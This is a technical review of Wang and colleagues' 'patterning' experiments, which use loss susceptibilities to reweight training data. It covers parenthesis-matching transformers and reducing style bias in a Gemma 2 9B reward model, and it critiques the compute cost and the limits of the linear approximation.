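A much simpler method might have worked as well. A short program can find induction tokens, because their definition depends only on the text. A network trained without loss on those tokens has little reason to learn induction, so one would expect the result without measuring a susceptibility. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model. Wang and Murfet did not compare their weights with weights on hand-picked induction tokens. To justify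 the computation, the susceptibility weights would have to produce a larger effect, or fewer side effects, than the hand-picked weights for the same total extra weight.

### Removing one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet edited the training text by hand to check that susceptibilities change when the data do. To remove the spacing fin from this model's maps, they replaced each run of spaces with a single space, and each run of spaces ending in a line break with a single line break. In the retrained network, the tokens that had formed the fin spread out near the tail of the map. Compared with the original model, the retrained network had slightly higher loss on the original text and almost the same loss on the edited text.

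They also tried to create a structure by giving each closing curly bracket in the training text a 50% chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 such brackets. The resulting network's loss on the original text was almost unchanged, and its map had a new fin, with tokens ordered by the number of delimiters before them.

The removal is the stronger test. Its map used the original text, which still contained long runs of spaces, so the change must be in the network. The map with the bracket fin used the edited text, and long runs of one symbol might produce a smooth trend in the susceptibilities of any network, even one that had rarely seen them. Mapping the original network on the edited text would show how much of the fin came from the change in training. Neither experiment tests the pseudo-inverse, because Wang and Murfet chose the edits by looking at the maps.

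### Choosing between two algorithms

In another experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two algorithms a network learns. They used a task designed by Li and co-authors, in which a small transformer decides whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data contain no sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as "))((". Two rules therefore classify every training example correctly. The Nested rule checks the order, while the Equal-Count rule only compares the totals. On the excluded sequences, a network's accuracy is near 1 if it uses Nested and near 0 if it uses Equal-Count.

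Among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours a lower local learning coefficient (LLC), so raising the LLC of one solution should make networks less likely to learn it. Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of the whole network's excess loss to each training sequence, at networks that had learned each rule. If the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large, the pseudo-inverse gives each sequence x a weight change proportional to

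χₓ(Equal-Count) − χₓ(Nested)

A positive change favours Nested. Wang and Murfet averaged the susceptibilities over the three networks that were closest to each rule, from a set of 30, and examined the extreme cases among 1,024 training sequences. Two kinds stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They had high susceptibilities in the Nested networks.
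- "Almost equal" sequences have totals that differ by two, and closing parentheses are usually ahead in the running count. They had high susceptibilities in the Equal-Count networks.

They generated about 18,000 new sequences of the first kind and 19,000 of the second, and built two training sets by replacing ordinary incorrect sequences with copies of the new ones. They then trained 100 networks on each set, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

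| Training set | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect in 15 existing networks | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, little change for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, most of all for Nested | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested sequences, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. This is the clearest success of patterning, because the LLC moved as intended and the effect on training was large. Both kinds of added sequence have totals that differ by two, yet they pushed training in opposite directions, so the networks were not simply responding to harder examples.

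The other training set also shifted networks the right way, but by a mechanism the calculation had not predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest the intervention was too large for a linear approximation. Another possible explanation is that the susceptibility of the excess loss is not the rate of change of the LLC. The two can have opposite signs, as in the earlier quartic example, and if they did here, even a tiny intervention could have moved the LLC the wrong way.

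The method also relied partly on human judgment, because Wang and Murfet looked for a pattern in the extreme sequences and generated more like them instead of applying the weights calculated with the pseudo-inverse. For the almost-equal set, the most extreme examples were correctly nested sequences without an obvious pattern, so they used incorrect ones that were nearly as extreme. Comparing the losses of Nested and Equal-Count networks on each sequence might find such examples with less computation, but Wang and Murfet did not report that comparison.

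### Reducing style bias in reward models

Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a much larger model. They turned Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion weights, into a reward model by training it on 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork dataset. Each pair has a prompt, a response that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The loss is −log σ(f), where f is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. In open preference datasets, the longer response is the chosen one 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models exaggerate this tendency.

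The benchmark RM-Bench measures the bias by presenting correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. On its Easy split, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. On Normal, the styles match, and on Hard, the incorrect answer is more elaborate. The method has five steps:

1. Sample weights near the trained reward model, and record the loss on every training pair and on each split.
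2. Calculate each pair's susceptibilities for the three split losses. These form its profile, xⱼ.
3. Choose a target for the three losses. The main one was (2, −1, −2), which raises the Easy loss and lowers the other two.
4. Score each pair as sⱼ = xⱼᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ × target. The score is high if extra weight on the pair would move the losses towards the target. The inverse matrix corrects for losses that tend to move together.
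5. Give the pair a weight of 1 + αsⱼ, with α = 250, and train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

Wang and colleagues chose the target and α after trying several combinations. They also used α = 350 with a finer target of fifteen losses, one for each split in each of five subject areas.

Some weights were negative (5.3% for the three-loss target and 18.1% for the finer one). For these, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the absolute weight. This is an approximation because it multiplies the intended gradient by e^f, where f is the pair's score gap. For a gap of 2, the gradient is about 7.4 times its intended size.

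The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-loss target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2, and the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, fell by 1.5 points. The reward model therefore relied less on style but did not become better at judging content. The gain on Hard was 36.0 points for chat, 13.7 for mathematics and 0.3 for code.

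These figures are somewhat optimistic because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so it is not a fully independent test.

Reweighting had a serious side effect, which the weights helped to explain. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and a good model should prefer an answer to a refusal. Accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer was preferred to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop to 13.3 points without weakening the gain on Hard. With the fifteen-loss target, the drop was only 1.7 points, but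 accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell further.

### Comparison with simpler methods

The closest published method, SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders to find features that represent formatting and suppresses them while the reward model runs. Its largest gain on Hard was 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 when it selected features using RM-Bench samples. SteerRM was tested on different reward models, so the comparison is loose. It needs no new training, whereas patterning needs a training run for each target, in addition to the roughly 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors used to estimate the susceptibilities.

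Better data can achieve more than either method. The second series of Skywork reward models were trained on 26 million curated pairs, and a version with 8 billion weights reached 70.1% on Hard and 91.9% on Easy. Patterning is useful mainly when collecting more data is too expensive.

Wang and colleagues also tested weights based only on length, which overshot, with 46.3% on Easy and 72.0% on Hard, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. The length rule is far more extreme than patterning, although they describe its scale as matched. Patterning's weights have a standard deviation of 0.56. Under the length rule, a pair whose chosen response is one standard deviation longer than average has a weight of about −1.5, which reverses its label. The test used one run and one strength, so it shows only that an aggressive length rule fails. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another strength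 might work better.

A comparison with gradients would be more informative. The observables here are ordinary losses and the damping is strong, at about 167 (t = 300, γ = 50,000), so each susceptibility may be close to the product of two gradients, which can be computed without sampling. Repeating the same five steps with gradient products would show whether the sampling contributes anything.

The weights also worked on models that Wang and colleagues never sampled. Weights from the 9-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 (standard error 1.6) for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family. Reusing weights within a family therefore saves computation. The transfer between models also suggests that much of what the weights capture is a property of the preference pairs, which a simpler measurement might detect.

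### How far the linear prediction holds

A linear prediction gives both the direction and the size of the changes in the losses. The predicted change is αβ times the target, and Wang and colleagues used β = 300/74,508, or about 0.004. With α = 250, αβ is about 1, so the Hard loss should fall by 2. That is probably impossible, because guessing gives a loss of only 0.69 and a loss cannot be negative. They acknowledge that the predicted changes are comparable in size to the losses themselves, and they use linear response only as a guide to direction.

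They also report a weaker intervention, with the target (4, −1, −2) and α = 100, which allows a rough check on size.

| Split | Predicted change in loss, stronger intervention | Change in accuracy (points) | Predicted change in loss, weaker intervention | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2.0 | −14.0 | +1.6 | −6.8 |
| Normal | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Hard | −2.0 | +14.2 | −0.8 | +9.2 |

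Easy and Hard moved in the predicted direction both times. Normal did not, since a lower loss should usually mean higher accuracy. The sizes of the changes did not scale as predicted either. In the stronger intervention, the predicted change for Hard was 2.5 times as large, but the accuracy gain was about 1.5 times as large. For Easy, the predicted change was 1.25 times as large, but the drop was about twice as large. The ratios need not agree exactly because loss and accuracy are different measures, but these errors go in opposite directions.

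The earlier rule of thumb, that t × h × (the standard deviation of the loss gap) should be well below 1, limits how large the standard deviation can be in the other experiments. In the parenthesis task, the almost-nested sequences replaced about 18% of the training data, so with t = 100 the standard deviation would have to be well below 0.055. For the language model, the share of reweighted tokens is not known. If 5% of tokens had a weight of 4, h would be 0.13, and with t = 30 the standard deviation would have to be well below 0.26. Some of these interventions could therefore be small enough for the local posterior but far too large for training, which accumulates the effect of the new data over thousands of steps.

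A further calculation could separate these two sources of error. Researchers can estimate the exact posterior average for a finite intervention by reweighting the weight samples they already have, provided that a few samples do not dominate the average. If the exact average matched the retrained networks but the linear prediction did not, the linear approximation would be at fault. If neither matched, the local posterior would be a poor model of training. Repeating the retraining with one fixed target and several values of α would show where the response stops being proportional to α. Each α would need to be large enough for its effect to exceed the variation between seeds, which is 1 to 3 points for accuracy on Hard.
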